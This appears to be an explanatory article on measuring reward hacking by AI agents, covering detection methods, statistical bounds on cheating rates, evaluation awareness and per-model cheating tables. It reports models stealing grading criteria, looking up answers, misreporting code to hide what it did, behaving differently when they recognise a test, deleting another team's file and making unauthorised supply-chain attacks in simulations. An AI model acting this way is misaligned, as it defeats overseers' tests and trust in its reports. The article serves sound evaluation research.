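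Searching is harder to classify than cheating. The benchmark's author checked 50 runs that the automatic rules had flagged and found three false alarms. All three were borderline cases in which a model had listed a folder without using what it found. A test of exploit-seeking might need to count that behaviour, but honest programmers list folders too. Testers can allow for this by running an earlier version of the same model on the same tasks and comparing how much each version explores.

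Asking a model whether it cheated is less reliable than examining its actions. AISI found that models did not consistently acknowledge their attempts to cheat and described the attempts as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood what the rules allowed. The models also often cheated without discussing it in their chain of thought. In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, 72 percent of exploits by models with visible reasoning came with an explicit justification, so a monitor that looked only for such justifications would have missed the other 28 percent.

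### Changing only whether the prompt mentions testing

Testers can check whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test by running the same task with two prompts that are identical except for one added sentence telling the model that it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) uses the term *evaluation invariance* for how similarly a model behaves whether or not it believes it is being evaluated. OpenAI reports that models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of alignment tests.

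A model that cheats less when the prompt mentions testing is not evaluation-invariant. Finding no difference is only weak evidence of invariance, because the model may have recognised the task as a test without being told. Mentioning testing might also reduce cheating just by reminding the model that someone cares about its conduct. The contrastive-belief measurement by Højmark and colleagues doesn't rely on such a mention, because it changes the model's beliefs through training.

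Recognising a test can also lead to more cheating. Rogero describes how Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking, then found the answers online and decoded them.

### What 1,000 clean trials rule out

Suppose a model uses no exploits in 1,000 independent trials. If it cheats with probability p in each trial, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^1000. The upper 95 percent bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

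p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003

The test therefore can't rule out a cheating rate of up to about 0.3 percent, or 3,000 exploits in a million similar training rollouts. At that rate, a training step with 256 rollouts has a 54 percent chance of containing at least one exploit, so training could start reinforcing cheating almost at once. To lower the bound to one in a million, testers would need about three million trials with no exploits.

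The calculation assumes that the test detects every exploit. If it detects only half, the bound doubles to 0.6 percent.

The bound also assumes that the trials are independent, and they may not be if the model attempts the same tasks repeatedly. The 1,000 trials might consist of 40 attempts at each of 25 tasks. If the model either always cheats on a task or never does, attempts after the first add no information. The test then has only 25 independent results, and the bound rises to about 11 percent.

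New kinds of task weaken the bound even more, because trials on familiar tasks don't measure how the model behaves on unfamiliar ones. If m is the share of new kinds of task in later training, the overall cheating rate is

(1 − m) × p_old + m × p_new

where p_old and p_new are the rates on familiar and new tasks. Even if the model never cheats on familiar tasks, a model that cheats on half of the new ones will cheat in 0.5 percent of all rollouts when m is just 1 percent. That is 5,000 exploits in a million rollouts, more than the original bound allowed.

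The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* provides a mild example of cheating rising when tasks get harder. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 never cheated on its standard tasks, which put the upper bound on each model's cheating rate at no more than 1.3 percent. The harder versions had the same loopholes, but a successful honest run typically took 23 steps instead of 12. On these, Sonnet cheated 1.8 percent of the time and Opus 1.2 percent. Neither increase is statistically significant alone, but the rate rose for all 13 models tested. Adding a new kind of loophole would be a bigger change to the test than making the honest work harder.

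### Released models in late 2026

In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of how models behave in its safety tests. The tracker's reward hacking benchmark measures the share of runs in which an agent cheats on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times.

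| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The benchmark's definition of cheating covers more than fooling a scorer. In one case, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files and deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using.

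The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be due to chance, but the order of models with similar scores is uncertain. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent. An average can also hide cheating that is concentrated in a few scenarios. A model that always cheated in one of the 25 scenarios and never in the others would score 4 percent.

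Some honeypot tests from the previous month suggest that such scores may depend on whether a model recognises a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one sentence to the start of a prompt: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 percent, while the earlier Fable 5.1's fell only from 57 to 53 percent. If the sentence made Fable 5.2 more likely to believe it was being tested, 34 percent is the better estimate of how often it cheats outside a test. Even that figure may be too low, because the model could have suspected a test in some runs without the sentence.

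peralice calls the findings "very tentative". They come from a few days' work, and the comparison used one honeypot and one added sentence, chosen because it was the most telling change in earlier tests. After a reader's comment, peralice also withdrew the post's original title, which had called the model paranoid.

On HoneyBench, a larger set of honeypots still in development, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10 percent of the time on average, mostly in two environments. The next-best model, Opus 5.5, cheated about 30 percent of the time. At first, peralice thought the automatic graders had wrongly flagged Fable 5.2, because its accounts of its work sounded honest. A closer look showed that it had misreported the numbers in its code in ways that hid what its solutions did.

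Fable 5.2 also cheated on a benchmark task whose flaws nobody had planted. It did some of the work outside the part of the program that the test measured, and tailored its solution to the evaluation data. peralice's impression from these tests is that Fable 5.2 lies, overclaims and exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 does. Its honeypot rate may therefore be low partly because it recognises planted loopholes.

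AISI's July report covers slightly older models. In its cybersecurity tests, a model has to find a hidden string of characters by breaking into a simulated system, while staying within set rules. A language model monitor looked for attempts to go beyond the task's scope or break a rule, such as searching the internet for solutions or attacking the test software. All five models attempted to cheat. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, gives the rates, based on 475 runs per model:

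| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

AISI treats its figures as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some attempts. It says that, as far as it knows, none of its published capability results include successful cheating, since people also review the transcripts. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less often, which AISI attributes to differences in training.

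The *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, from May 2026, tested even older models, so it provides little evidence about current ones. Exploit rates ranged from zero for the two Claude 4.5 models to 13.9 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The benchmark supports AISI's point about training, because DeepSeek-V3, built on the same pretrained model as R1-Zero, cheated only 0.6 percent of the time. After pretraining, R1-Zero was trained only with RL, while V3 learned mainly by imitating examples. Their training also differed in other ways, so RL may not explain the whole gap.

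### Why the rates differ so much

The same model can have a very low rate in one test and a high rate in another. The next table includes results from Ozer and Nti's coding tasks.

| Model | Test | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Ozer and Nti's coding tasks | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Gray Swan | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | HoneyBench | About 30% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Gray Swan | 4.1% |
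| Claude Fable 5.2 | HoneyBench | About 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | AISI's cybersecurity tasks | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Ozer and Nti's coding tasks | 86% |

Part of the variation comes from the opportunities and pressures in each test. An agent with internet access can look up a published solution, which was impossible in the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*. Ozer and Nti's models could not pass every test without breaking the specification, while those in the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* always had an honest way to succeed. Testers may also choose tasks because models tend to cheat on them. According to METR, as quoted by Rogero, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80 percent of its attempts at an early version of the MirrorCode tasks, often by trying to steal the grading criteria.

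Measured cheating rates also depend on how testers count. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) had 22 models attempt 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts and checked all 1,518 runs for cheating. Under the ordinary prompt, the models passed 41.5 percent of the time, and 37.1 percent of those passes involved cheating, so passes with cheating made up about 15 percent of all attempts. Earlier audits found much lower rates. NIST found cheating in 0.3 percent of logs from the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench, and another study found it in 3.4 percent of successful runs. The audits covered different sets of models, and NIST's figure includes logs from failed runs.

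The prompt can also change how much models cheat and how they do it. In the same study, the strictest instruction, which listed prohibited behaviours and threatened automatic failure, reduced the tendency to cheat from 33.0 to 8.5 percent. The remaining cheating shifted from web searches to probing the test infrastructure, another case of substitution. Cheating increased in four models, but each model attempted each task only once per prompt, so some of those increases may be due to chance.

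Whether cheating counts as success can distort estimates of what a model can do. METR estimates the length of tasks that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long they take a person. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was about 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating as failure and roughly ten times that when it counted cheating as success.

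A good result on ordinary tasks may also not carry over to a specialised area. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (September 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra took unauthorised actions in simulated cybersecurity tests more often than GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The actions included supply-chain attacks, which reach a target by tampering with software it relies on. GPT-6.2 Astra, which has the lowest rate in Gray Swan's table, is a later model and may behave differently, but Gray Swan's benchmark of ordinary tasks can't show whether it does.

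### What a developer would have to publish

These public rates don't show whether a particular countermeasure reduced exploit-seeking, because a low rate might come from some other part of the model's training. To show this, a developer would have to test the same model before and after the countermeasure, using exploits that were not part of it.

The developer should also report how often each version finds those exploits when asked to look. If unprompted use fell from 20 to 1 percent while the share found on request stayed at 35 percent, that would be good evidence that the model had become less inclined to look. If the share found on request fell too, say to 2 percent, the model might simply have become worse at finding loopholes, and that would offer less protection against obvious loopholes.

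The counts should include failed attempts and searches that found nothing, with solvable and impossible tasks counted separately. Readers also need the number of distinct tasks, the number of runs, and an estimate of how many exploits the detector misses. They could not calculate a meaningful bound from the overall rate alone.

Developers also need to report how behaviour changes when a model recognises a test. In an automated audit, Anthropic found internal signs that Claude Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test, and that this affected its behaviour, in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5. But cheema points out that Anthropic published little about how large the effect was, or whether it made the model behave better or worse. Results from matched prompts, with and without a mention of testing, would help answer this.

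Even a model that passes all these tests might quickly learn to cheat again, as Beigi and colleagues' retrained model did once they restored the flawed reward. A developer could test for this by training both the model and a copy from before the countermeasure on a task with a new loophole, then publishing how many training steps each takes to start cheating regularly.

Publishing the test tasks would let later models train on them, so Gray Swan keeps its tasks private. An outside evaluator could run private tests on both versions of a model and publish the method and the counts, if the developer shared the earlier version. Funding could compromise the evaluator's independence. Gray Swan pays for its own public evaluations under a written conflict-of-interest policy, but Faisal notes that Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI developers.
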